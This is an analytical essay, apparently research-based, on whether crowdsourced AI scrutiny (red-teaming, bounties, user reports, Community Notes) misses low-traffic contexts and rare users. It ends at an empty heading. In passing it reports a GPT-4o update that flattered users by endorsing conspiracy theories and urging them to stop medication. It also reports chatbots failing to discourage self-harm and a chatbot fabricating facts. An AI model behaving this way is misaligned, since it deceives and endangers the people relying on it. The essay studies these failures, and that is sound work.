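# Does crowdsourced scrutiny of deployed AI neglect low-traffic contexts and rare users?

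## What is crowdsourced scrutiny, and why might it miss rare cases?

Crowdsourced scrutiny of artificial intelligence is the search for faults in AI systems by many people outside the company that built them. Some enter organised contests or work for rewards. Others are ordinary users who run into a problem and complain, or journalists who follow up the complaint. Developers test their products before release, but a chatbot has too many uses for any company to try them all, and outsiders have found many of the faults that developers missed.

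In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, treat the episode as partly luck. The fault seemed to affect every kind of user, and examples of it were funny or alarming enough to spread. A failure that affects only a small share of users may never get that attention. If outsiders find faults mainly in the most common uses of a system, its rarer uses will appear free of faults even when they aren't.

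### The four channels

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Public red-teaming opens this work to people with no training in it. According to *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, these participants may stumble on uses that specialists would not think of. The paper gives failures across cultures and languages as an example. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses three large public red-teaming events, including a national pilot in the United States and a challenge run by Singapore. For the US pilot, held online in autumn 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 people to provoke as many rule-breaking answers as they could from three language models. Singapore's challenge looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

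A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of faults. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes the usual terms, under which the organisation pays for faults found within a stated scope and generally pays nothing for a fault someone else has already reported. The scope can be a short list of systems and fault types, or everything the organisation runs.

User reports range from a click on a thumbs-down button to a long form. They come from people who were using the product when it went wrong, not from people recruited to report problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, some meant for security researchers and some for anyone, and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

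The remaining channel is public discovery. Someone notices odd behaviour and posts about it, other people try to reproduce it, and the press may take it up. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe how Twitter users established that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, although the company had tested the service for bias beforehand. Incident databases are public collections of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and they record such discoveries. Two of the main ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, let anyone submit a record, have editors review it before publication, and give the submitter no reward (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Much of the material is news coverage, so the records have the same gaps as the news. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors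 of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about them is unavoidable.

### Rare contexts, rare users and small deployments

A context is a combination of task, language, place, product and kind of user. Its exposure is the amount of use it gets, and a low-traffic context accounts for a small share of a system's total use. For example, asking a popular chatbot about pesticide doses in a language with few speakers falls in a low-traffic context. The prompt is unusual, but a tester who thought of it could try it.

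A rare user is a person whose language, disability, health, situation or way of using the system is uncommon among its users. Such a person may still type very common prompts. Someone recovering from an eating disorder who asks for a diet plan uses the same words as thousands of other people, but an answer that suits them may be dangerous for this person. A tester who repeats the prompt sees nothing wrong. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, extends the point to chatbots that adapt to each user's history. Most audits send prompts to a system that has no memory of the user, so they can miss harms that build up over a long exchange with one person. A company could try to learn from each user what that user finds harmful, but Cha argues that the extra labour and loss of privacy would fall hardest on people from marginalised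 groups. This is a position paper that argues such harms can be missed but does not measure how often this happens.

A small deployment is a product with few users, often built on a widely used model. A clinic's booking assistant might run on the same model as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The clinic's patients may be typical and their questions routine. Only the instructions, data and software that the clinic's supplier has built around the model are unusual. A fault in the underlying model will probably appear first in a busier product, but a fault in what the supplier built can appear only at the clinic.

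Most reports lack the information needed to tell those two sorts of fault apart. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it. People use Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, through a website, a programming interface, and other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the reporting systems in the survey collect the model's name but take the other details only as free text, or not at all.

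### Four kinds of neglect

A fault can escape attention because nobody tests the context in which it occurs. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches", because the idea of checking for this had never come up.

People may also notice a fault late, and the longer they take, the more harm it does. The clearest example comes from COVID-19 vaccination. After the first vaccinations, doctors began to see cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and at first discussed it as a side effect for patients in general. Later analysis of a US reporting system for vaccine side effects suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that an earlier breakdown of the same reports by age and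 sex could have revealed this.

Someone may notice a fault and not report it. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know what reporting routes existed, or which one applied to the flaw they had found, and an ordinary user is unlikely to know more. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for such reports.

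Finally, a report may arrive and change nothing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation based on the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found troubling trends in them. In AI, a flaw in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to one another.

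These kinds of neglect need different remedies. Recruiting more testers will not help where reports already go unread, and a better reporting form will not bring in reports of a fault that no user can recognise.

### A simple model of reporting

The flow of reports from ordinary use depends on four quantities:

expected reports per month = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

Uses are the exposure. The failure rate is the share of uses that go wrong. The last two terms are the share of failures that someone notices and the share of noticed failures that someone reports; multiplied together they give the reporting rate, the chance that a failure leads to a report once it has happened. (The phrase can also refer to speed, that is, how soon the report comes.)

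The number of incident reports can rise while the failure rate falls, though people tend to read the count as a measure of the failure rate alone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users raised the subject. The AI Incident Database held two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold increase. From company statements and usage figures, the researchers estimated that bad conversations rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from roughly 60% to roughly a third, although more people were being failed in total. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot,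 and the researchers claim only medium confidence in them. Even if the estimates are far off, the number of bad conversations would still greatly exceed the dozen records.

The equation also shows why rare contexts produce few reports. In an example with invented, round numbers, the common context has a million uses a month and fails once in 10,000 uses, which makes 100 failures a month. Users notice half of these failures and report 1 in 100 of those they notice, which produces one report every two months on average. The rare context has a thousand uses a month, and each use is a hundred times as likely to fail.

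| | Common context | Rare context | Rare context where users notice less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures per month | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share noticed | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of noticed failures reported | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Reports per month | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average wait for a report | 2 months | 20 months | 100 months |

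If users in both contexts notice and report failures at the same rates, the rare context produces a report every 20 months. If its users notice only a tenth of the failures, the wait grows to 100 months, more than eight years. Yet a person who used the system once a day would meet failures far more often in the rare context, about every three months, compared with about once in 27 years in the common one.

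In both of the first two columns, one failure in 200 leads to a report, so nobody is treating the rare context unfairly. The problem arises when someone has to act on the reports. Suppose a developer investigates a fault after three similar complaints. These take six months on average to accumulate in the common context. In the rare one they take five years, and by then the product may be very different.

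Now suppose there are a thousand rare contexts, each with its own fault. Together they have 10,000 failures a month, against 100 in the common context, and with half of the failures noticed they produce 50 reports a month. That is a hundred times as many as the common context produces, so almost all the reports the developer receives concern rare cases. But if the reports arrive independently, about 550 of the thousand contexts will produce none in a year, about 330 will produce exactly one, and only about 120 will produce two or more. Each report looks like a stray complaint, and no single context shows a pattern. Pooling the reports could reveal a common cause if many of the faults have one, but otherwise the developer is left with a long list of separate problems.

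For ordinary chat, assuming that users notice half of all failures looks generous, and the last column of the table may be nearer the truth. The most useful evidence is *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which used an AI model to classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed. Some users who gave no overt sign must still have noticed the problem, since the most common pattern was a user leaving abruptly. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still classified as invisible by the same method. No real user saw the new answers, so that last result is an inference about how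 people would have reacted.

Whether an error gets noticed also depends on what the user knows. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where mistakes are easy to check and many users are experts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small fact-check of chatbot conversations in which 9 of 12 answers with factual claims contained an error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes, while an expert on Italian comics kept questioning the chatbot until its fabrication came to light. In rare contexts, a native speaker of a small language will spot a garbled sentence at once, but someone who relies on the chatbot to translate into that language won't.

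Reporting seems to be rarer still. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Their messages sounded displeased in about 7% of turns, so even if every click had been a complaint, there would have been only about one complaint for every twelve displeased messages. Writing a report takes much more effort than clicking, so one in a hundred is a plausible guess.

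### What the model leaves out

The equation describes people who meet failures by accident. Deliberate testers don't have to follow traffic. The organisers of a red-teaming event can give a language with few users as many hours as English, and some organisers do spread their effort deliberately, as in Singapore's exercise. They can also leave a subject out. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that instructions limit which harms testers can find, so whoever writes them decides what is covered.

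People who look for faults also differ in why they choose to look where they do. Money can draw them towards neglected areas or away from them. A bounty that pays only the first finder gives people a reason to search where few others are looking, but only within the programme's scope. Those seeking fame have reason to focus on big products, because faults in obscure ones attract less attention. Conviction can lead one rare user to contribute more scrutiny than many indifferent users, which an average reporting rate would not capture. The researcher Joy Buolamwini began to study facial analysis after a program she was using failed to detect her own face, as Shen and colleagues recount, and went on to measure how commercial products performed on people of different genders and skin tones.

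Reports are also not always independent. After the first posts about Twitter's cropping, other users ran their own trials and built on each other's results, so one observation led more people to look for the problem. A rare context can benefit from this if one person's complaint prompts others to investigate. It may also benefit when it shares a faulty model with a busier product, whose users complain first and get the model repaired.

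### What would show neglect

We can conclude little from a low report count in a rare context. The equation predicts a low count even if everyone is equally observant and equally ready to complain, and a context where the AI works perfectly would produce no reports either. Counts alone cannot distinguish few incidents from under-reporting, as *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) showed for residents' complaints to city agencies.

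Better evidence would compare what happens after failures in rare and common contexts. If the same fault produces fewer reports per failure in rare contexts, or is reported later or repaired less often, then low use alone does not explain the difference. Researchers could also choose rare contexts at random, test them, and count the serious faults that none of the four channels had found. Deliberate testing is best judged by comparing the effort a context receives with the failures it contains, since the context's share of traffic may be a poor guide to either.

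Several findings would be evidence against neglect. Random tests might turn up few failures in rare contexts, or mostly failures that developers already knew about from busier ones. Red-teamers and bounty hunters might spend a larger share of their time on unusual languages, products and users than the share of overall use these account for. And if the number of reports per failure were similar across contexts, the crowd would be reporting failures in rare contexts as reliably as elsewhere, and the fault would lie with whoever receives the scattered reports and reads them one at a time.

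## Does crowd moderation reach obscure posts and small languages?

Some of the best evidence on what a crowd chooses to check comes from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts. The volunteers check people's posts rather than the behaviour of AI systems, but X publishes every note and rating, so researchers can see which posts were examined and which were passed over. This is much harder to see with chatbot complaints, because outsiders can't see the conversations that led to no complaint. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) counts 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings between January 2021 and October 2026.

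### How X decides which notes to display

Contributors need a verified phone number and an account in good standing. At first they can only rate other people's notes, and they earn the right to write by giving ratings that match each note's eventual outcome. A writer marks a post as potentially misleading or not misleading, explains why, and usually links to a source. Only other contributors see the note at this stage. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X never displays a note that defends a post as accurate.

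In the pilot version X simply displayed the note with the most helpful ratings, and contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side. Its present method, called a bridging algorithm, places raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints inferred from past ratings. In simplified form, it models each rating as

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

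A note's own helpfulness score stays low if forty people on one side of the scale like it and nobody on the other side has rated it, because their shared viewpoint is enough to explain their approval. The score rises if ten people from each side like it, because viewpoint can't explain that agreement.

The method needs many raters with differing views. A small language community may have few raters, or nearly all of them may share the same views, so a correct note can wait indefinitely for approval. X has tried to allow for this by running several versions of the algorithm, some of which make it easier for notes to pass in places where the programme is new or in languages other than English (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025).

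Even in large communities, most notes get no verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87.7% of notes from the programme's first four years still lacked enough ratings. X displayed 8.3%, after an average delay of 26 hours. Raters may not agree on a note even when a post gets a lot of attention. Donald Trump's police mugshot post of August 2023 attracted 90 notes, the most of any post, and X displayed none of them.

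### Popular posts and obscure ones

To compare popular posts with obscure ones, researchers need a set of posts that the volunteers did not choose themselves. Wack and Warren built one from questions to Grok, X's AI assistant. Users who doubt a post often reply to it with a question such as "@grok is this true?" The researchers took a 10% random sample of these queries from January and February 2026 and identified the posts they were about. They dropped deleted posts, and also replies, which seldom receive notes. That left 29,294 posts. They then looked for notes on these posts in the data that X released in October 2026.

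Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and these posts had received 33.6% of the likes. X was showing a note on 3.3% of the posts, and these had received 5.3% of the likes. The contrast is greater when the posts are divided into fifths by number of likes.

| | Least-liked fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Most-liked fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median likes | 161 | 1,400 | 4,394 | 11,151 | 36,039 |
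| Posts with any note | 1.2% | 5.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 34.4% |
| Posts with a displayed note | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Displayed, as a share of posts with any note | about 8% | 19% | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| Posts Grok judged true, among those it judged true or false | 54.9% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 49.1% |

Contributors were about 29 times as likely to write a note on a post in the top fifth as on one in the bottom fifth. The last row suggests that differences in the rate of falsehoods explain little of this gap, since Grok classified about 45% of the least-liked posts and about 51% of the most-liked as false. Its verdicts are a rough guide. In earlier research that Wack and Warren cite, a previous version's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers' verdicts matched one another's only slightly more often, at 59.3%. Still, Grok's error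 rates would have to differ greatly between popular and unpopular posts to hide a 29-fold difference in the rate of falsehoods.

Most of the gap between popular and obscure posts comes from which posts contributors choose to write notes on. The rating stage widens it for the least popular posts, where only about one in twelve posts with notes had one displayed, although that figure rests on a handful of posts. Rating narrows the gap for the most popular posts. Contributors wrote notes on a third of these, but only 18% of the posts with notes had one displayed, compared with 27% in the middle fifth by popularity, perhaps because famous posts divide people more.

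Whether this amounts to neglect depends on how it is measured. The typical post in the top fifth had about 220 times as many likes as the typical post in the bottom fifth, so the less popular posts received more notes relative to their audience. This comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because a share that starts at 1.2% could never have risen 220-fold. But when a reader comes across a doubtful post in the bottom fifth, the chance that anyone has written a note on it is about 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 3 in the top fifth.

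The sample also leaves out the posts that matter most for this question. It includes only posts that someone had publicly doubted, and a post with 161 likes is not obscure. The search phrases were in English. Likes are only a stand-in for views, and the researchers counted them in August 2026, after many notes had appeared. Since a displayed note tends to reduce later likes, the 5.3% figure may be too low.

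Contributors' descriptions of their own work fit the pattern. For *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities*, Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five X users, including early members of the programme. One said they wouldn't care about "some anonymous person with no followers", because nobody would see the post. Two had made watchlists of high-profile accounts. Five interviews are weak evidence on their own, but Mohammadi and colleagues cite a larger study by Drolsbach and Pröllochs, which found that contributors favour posts by influential users, while experts more often pick less influential accounts.

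Product design can also reduce the attention that obscure posts get. Meta's version of the programme, for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, ranks the notes awaiting ratings partly by how many views the post has had, according to *Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Raters are therefore less likely to see a note on a post with few views.

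A large audience makes a note more likely, but many widely seen posts still don't get one. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* covers 894 posts that professional fact-checkers in 22 countries had identified as misinformation around the 2024 European elections. By November 2024, only 86 had a displayed note. Those 86 averaged about 730,000 views, while the 615 posts with no note, label or deletion averaged about 920,000. If the crowd simply covered the most visible posts, the posts with notes should have the higher average. These averages are weak evidence, since a few viral posts can shift them and a note may itself reduce a post's views. Science Feedback is also a fact-checking organization, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers can't replace fact-checkers. But the result agrees with ISD's *The trust consensus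 paradox*, in which only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 received a visible note.

Volunteers have limited time, so it is reasonable for them to check popular posts first and ignore accounts without followers. If two posts are equally false and equally harmful to those who believe them, correcting the one with a hundred times the readers does about a hundred times the good. This argument is weaker when a small audience has more to lose, as when a false evacuation notice circulates in one village, and because nobody knows early on which posts will spread. Research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite found that a note took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Volunteers who wait for a post to become popular will usually be too late to prevent most of the harm.

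### Large languages and small ones

Stewart and colleagues examined the 671,358 notes that contributors wrote between September 2024 and June 2025, after X had opened the programme worldwide. They used software to identify each note's language and found 79 languages. Five of these (English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and French) accounted for over 90% of the notes, and 34 had ten notes or fewer. The table lists some of the larger languages.

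| Language | Writers | Notes | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% |
| Japanese | 11,494 | 58,776 | 11.6% |
| German | 4,440 | 14,891 | 7.1% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 16.5% |
| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% |
| Serbian | 494 | 1,818 | 24.3% |
| Persian | 348 | 1,019 | 10.2% |

Crowd moderation can evidently work in a small community. Serbian had fewer than 500 note writers, yet its notes were three times as likely as English ones to be shown publicly. X's more lenient versions of the algorithm may partly explain this.

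Languages with fewer notes had a smaller share of them displayed, on average. The average share was 10.9% for languages with over 1,000 notes and 7.3% for those with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none displayed. Stewart and colleagues infer that X's adjustments stop working below about 100 notes.

Small note counts explain part of that last result. A language with five notes would have none displayed about two times in three even if its notes passed at the English rate, and most of the 48 languages had ten or fewer. However, fourteen had between 11 and 99 notes, and at least eight of those had none displayed. At the English rate, one would expect fewer than six, even if all fourteen had only 11 notes each. The system therefore probably does fail below some size, though the evidence is weaker than "42 of 48" suggests. The software may also have mislabelled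 some notes in the rarest languages, since one of the languages with a single note was Ido, an invented language.

The most detailed counts for neglected languages concern South Asia. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025) found 1,737 notes in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and other South Asian languages in an archive of 1.85 million, or 0.094%. The Center's research director gives a slightly lower count of 1,608, and adds that only 37 of those had ever appeared in public (Bassett (2025), in *How X’s Community Notes Leave South Asians Disproportionately Exposed to Misinformation*). That is 2.3%, compared with about 8% for notes in general.

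The Center also reports that fewer than 40% of South Asian notes pass the algorithm's tests, compared with about 65% of English ones. These percentages can't be shares of all notes, because X displays fewer than one in ten English notes. The count of 37 is therefore the better guide. The Center studies hate movements and wants X to recruit more contributors in the region, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage.

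A later count gives a similar result, though it too comes from an interested party, the Trusted Information Alliance, an Indian group that wants Meta to keep its professional fact-checkers. The Alliance's submission, *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), reports 2,241 notes in Indian languages by December 2025, of which 55 (2.5%) were rated helpful. About 97% had no verdict, compared with 88% of English notes in the study by Stewart and colleagues. Bengali, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, had ten notes from eight writers, and none were rated helpful.

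Both groups blame a lack of raters. Bengali looks like a clear case of this, but Hindi is less clear. Hindi had 389 writers, more than Persian had in the ten months that Stewart and colleagues studied, but only 3.2% of its notes had a helpful rating, against 10.2% in Persian. These counts are of writers, and the number of active raters could be quite different. Hindi contributors may also be more divided, or may write more about party politics, where agreement is hardest. The Center found that note-writing in South Asian languages rises ten- to twentyfold for two or three weeks around elections and then falls back. Contributors who are active only around elections will write mostly about divisive politics, and won't be there to check a rumour about a vaccine or a flood at other times.

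A language may have few notes because it has few posts to check. Stewart and colleagues had no count of posts by language, and they point out that bilingual users may post mainly in one language, or that some communities may share fewer checkable claims. A rough calculation is possible for South Asia. The Center estimates that the region has about 4.9% of X's monthly users, roughly fifty times its languages' share of notes. Many of these users post in English, and notes on those posts count as English. But assuming they post as often as everyone else, a fivefold gap would remain even if nine-tenths of their posts were in English. The gap would close only if no more than about 2% of their posts were in South Asian languages. The programme's late arrival in India, in April 2024, is not enough to explain the gap either, because Indian languages still made up only 0.1% of notes in the later period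 that Stewart and colleagues studied.

Other comparisons also suggest that the amount of volunteer checking isn't proportional to the number of users. X opened the programme in Germany and Italy in the same month, but Stewart and colleagues found 4.6 times as many notes in German as in Italian. By Science Feedback's figures, X had about 2.2 times as many users in Germany and Austria as in Italy, which leaves German with about twice as many notes per user. Among EU countries, Science Feedback found 2.44 notes per 1,000 users in Denmark and 0.08 in Hungary. The Danish figure is doubtful, because it implies nearly 2,900 notes in Danish in ten months, while Stewart and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 in a later period of the same length. But the next-highest rate, Slovakia's, was still about 16 times Hungary's, and Slovakia had fewer than half as many users. Science Feedback describes these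 as published notes, but the totals are so high that they probably include notes X never displayed.

The surplus in one language does little for another, because only about 16% of writers have written in more than one. Even the contributor who used the most languages, 17, wrote 412 of 500 notes in English. However, one determined person can make a big difference to a niche. Mohammadi and colleagues found a single account, apparently automated, that had written 33,186 notes, nearly all of them warnings about cryptocurrency scams. That is around twenty times as many notes as all contributors had written in South Asian languages.

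Communities with few raters are also easier to manipulate. The Oversight Board cites research in which 5–20% of raters, acting in bad faith, could keep chosen helpful notes from appearing. In a language with twenty active raters, that is one to four people. The Board also warns that when a minority has few raters of its own, two larger groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against it, and the algorithm could classify a hostile note as helpful because both groups endorse it. The Board therefore advises Meta to delay the programme wherever it can't recruit enough contributors from each language group.

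Wikipedia, a much older crowd project, has spread further across languages. According to Stewart and colleagues, it had 342 language editions in December 2025, but the ten largest contained nearly half of all articles. Articles outside the English edition tend to be shorter and cite fewer references. This evidence shows where volunteers write, which may differ from where they catch mistakes. How long vandalism survives on rarely read pages would be a closer parallel to neglected AI failures, but article counts don't measure that.

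### From public posts to private conversations

The shortage of reviewers is the evidence here that applies most directly to AI. Someone who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Bengali needs other people who read Bengali to confirm it, just as a note-writer does. Requiring several independent confirmations before a developer acts might filter out mistaken reports in English, but it could block nearly every report in a language with three testers. X's experience suggests that lowering the threshold helps some small communities but can't help those with almost no members. It also suggests that developers shouldn't assume every group of users will include enough reviewers.

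The pull towards popular posts applies less well to chatbots. Everyone who opens a post on X sees the same text and like count, so volunteers can look for the posts with the largest audience. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and volunteers can't browse other people's conversations to find the worst or most widely read answers. The crowd therefore can't favour popular answers over obscure ones. It may still favour popular products and familiar subjects, but we can't tell from Community Notes how strongly.

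Chatbot users also lack a protection that X's users have, because their conversations are private. A better-informed stranger may see a false post on X and correct it, but only the person misled by a false answer in a private chat can object to it. In that respect even the most common uses of a chatbot resemble an obscure post, and a rare user with an unusual problem has no chance that an expert will happen to see the answer and correct it.

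Grok, an AI system, answers users publicly on X, where anyone can challenge what it writes. But its answers are replies, and Community Notes rarely appear on replies. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check. The notes programme therefore probably corrects very few of Grok's own mistakes.

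## Do bug hunters look at obscure software and small AI deployments?

Unlike the volunteers on X, who choose from posts that anyone can read, people who hunt for security flaws choose among websites and programs, often for money and often only where the owner allows it. Researchers have studied their reports for more than a decade. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, but AI companies now run similar bounties on the same platforms, so it is a reasonable guide to what bug hunters will examine under those bounties.

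### How a bounty directs effort

A hunter who works for money can expect to earn roughly

expected earnings = (chance of being first to report a valid fault × payment) − cost of searching

Scope rules decide which faults are valid, and competition lowers a hunter's chance of being the first to report one. The formula doesn't include the number of people who use a product, but that number could make the product more or less attractive to hunters. A popular product may offer larger bounties and have more features to search, but other hunters have probably searched it already.

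Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 159 hunters to rate the factors they consider when choosing a programme, then converted the ratings into weights. The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Scope had the highest weight (0.156), followed by expected reward (0.120). Familiarity with the company had a weight of only 0.047, so a hunter would rank scope above it about 77% of the time. Hunters also rated reputation as one of the least important benefits of the work. These motives are self-reported, and a hunter who cares little about their own reputation may still think first of companies they have heard of.

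The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters, and half of them preferred newer programmes, where they expected to find more undiscovered faults. Six preferred older programmes, partly because staff there had more experience of handling reports. One hunter deliberately looked for programmes that paid nothing, because faults were easier to find there. Competition seems to push some hunters away from busy targets.

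However, hunters' skills limit which targets they choose. Fifteen of the 24 hunters preferred technology they already knew. A hunter can move from a famous shop's website to an obscure one without learning much, since both probably run on similar software, but moving from English to Bengali is much harder. Competition may therefore spread hunters across small products more easily than across small languages.

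### Why hunters move on

The most detailed study of hunters' movements is *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). It uses rewards up to February 2016 from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other organisations. Most programmes received a burst of reports within weeks of opening. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By this rule, a programme in its tenth week receives about 40% as many valid reports as in its first, and after a year about 20%. The rule describes the typical programme, but Twitter's received reports at an almost constant rate.

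To explain the decline, Maillart and colleagues start from a simple model, which assumes that each find multiplies a hunter's chance of making another by the same fraction. If the fraction were one half, the chances would run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The data follow a somewhat different curve. Within a single programme, the frequency of a hunter's *k*-th find fell as *k*^−1.85, so tenth finds were about 28% as common as fifth finds. Total rewards grew only as *k*^1.40, so the expected payoff, which is the product of the two, shrinks as *k*^−0.45.

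When the researchers counted each hunter's finds across all programmes, the payoff grew slightly instead, as *k*^0.19. A hunter therefore does better by moving between programmes than by staying in one. The calculation leaves out the effort of searching, which the researchers couldn't measure. That effort probably increases as the easy faults run out, which would strengthen the case for moving.

Older programmes lose reports when new ones launch. In the simplest version of the researchers' statistical model, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. An obscure company could benefit for a while, because a new programme attracts bug hunters even if few people know the company's name. But the benefit fades, and a small company can't keep relaunching.

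Even among programmes of the same age and average payment, a website with a tenfold worse traffic rank received over 20 fewer reports a month in three of the model's four versions. In the fourth, which adjusts for lasting differences between programmes, the association was about a third as strong. Jens Grossklags, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for such a pattern at a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conference in 2016. Popular sites attract more attention, and they tend to offer more services, so there is more to attack. We can't tell from a higher number of reports which reason applies.

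A fall in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. Grossklags told the conference that most of the busier HackerOne programmes he had studied were receiving fewer reports over time, and took this as a sign that their security was improving. The later finding that hunters leave for newer programmes offers another possible explanation, which is that fewer people were looking. Both may be true, but a small company that receives few reports can't assume that its software is safe.

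### Who invites hunters in

Hunters can join a programme only if one exists. In *VDPCollect*, Decker and Hantke (2026) gathered 843 public programmes from four large platforms. Some of these programmes accept reports but pay nothing. They then counted how many popular websites had names matching one of the programmes.

| Websites, by popularity | Share matching a programme |
|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 17.7% |
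| Top 10,000 | 7.4% |
| Top 50,000 | 4.0% |
| Top 100,000 | 3.2% |

If each group includes the ones above it, as the labels suggest, the share among sites ranked between 50,000 and 100,000 is only about 2.4%. The matching was also generous enough to count the main site of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, as covered because a programme included its Swedish site. But the count leaves out private programmes and those that companies such as Google run for themselves, so the true share among the largest sites is probably higher and the drop steeper.

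Permission matters because testing a website without it can be a crime. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, of whom 16 considered it risky to work for a programme without a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow the rules. Six wouldn't consider such a programme. Most of the websites in the table have no public programme that makes this promise, and less popular sites are less likely to have one.

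Decker and Hantke also compared the security of websites in programmes with that of popular websites. They looked for script injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and confirmed it on 3 programme sites (0.16%) and 41 popular ones (0.49%). If the flaw were equally common in both groups, we would expect about 8 of the 44 affected sites to be in programmes, and chance would produce 3 or fewer about 3% of the time. The researchers considered the numbers too small for their own statistical test. Several other measures, based on many more cases, also favoured the programme sites. For example, 8.1% of programme pages used outdated code with known flaws, compared with 15.9% of popular pages. Other measures showed little difference, and a few favoured the popular sites, which less often had settings that let a browser run risky kinds of script.

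Programme sites seem more secure overall, but the programmes may not be the reason. A company that invites hunters probably already has money and security staff, and it chooses which of its systems they may test. The popular sites also loaded code from more outside sources, often for advertising, which gave them more ways to be vulnerable. The researchers examined about 8.7 pages per popular site but only 3.4 per programme site, so they had more chances to find a flaw on a popular site. A fairer test would follow the same websites before and after they opened a programme.

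The comparison is even less informative about obscure websites. Most of the "popular" group came from the world's top 10,000 sites, so a small clinic's or local charity's website would appear in neither group.

### What happened when hunters needed no invitation

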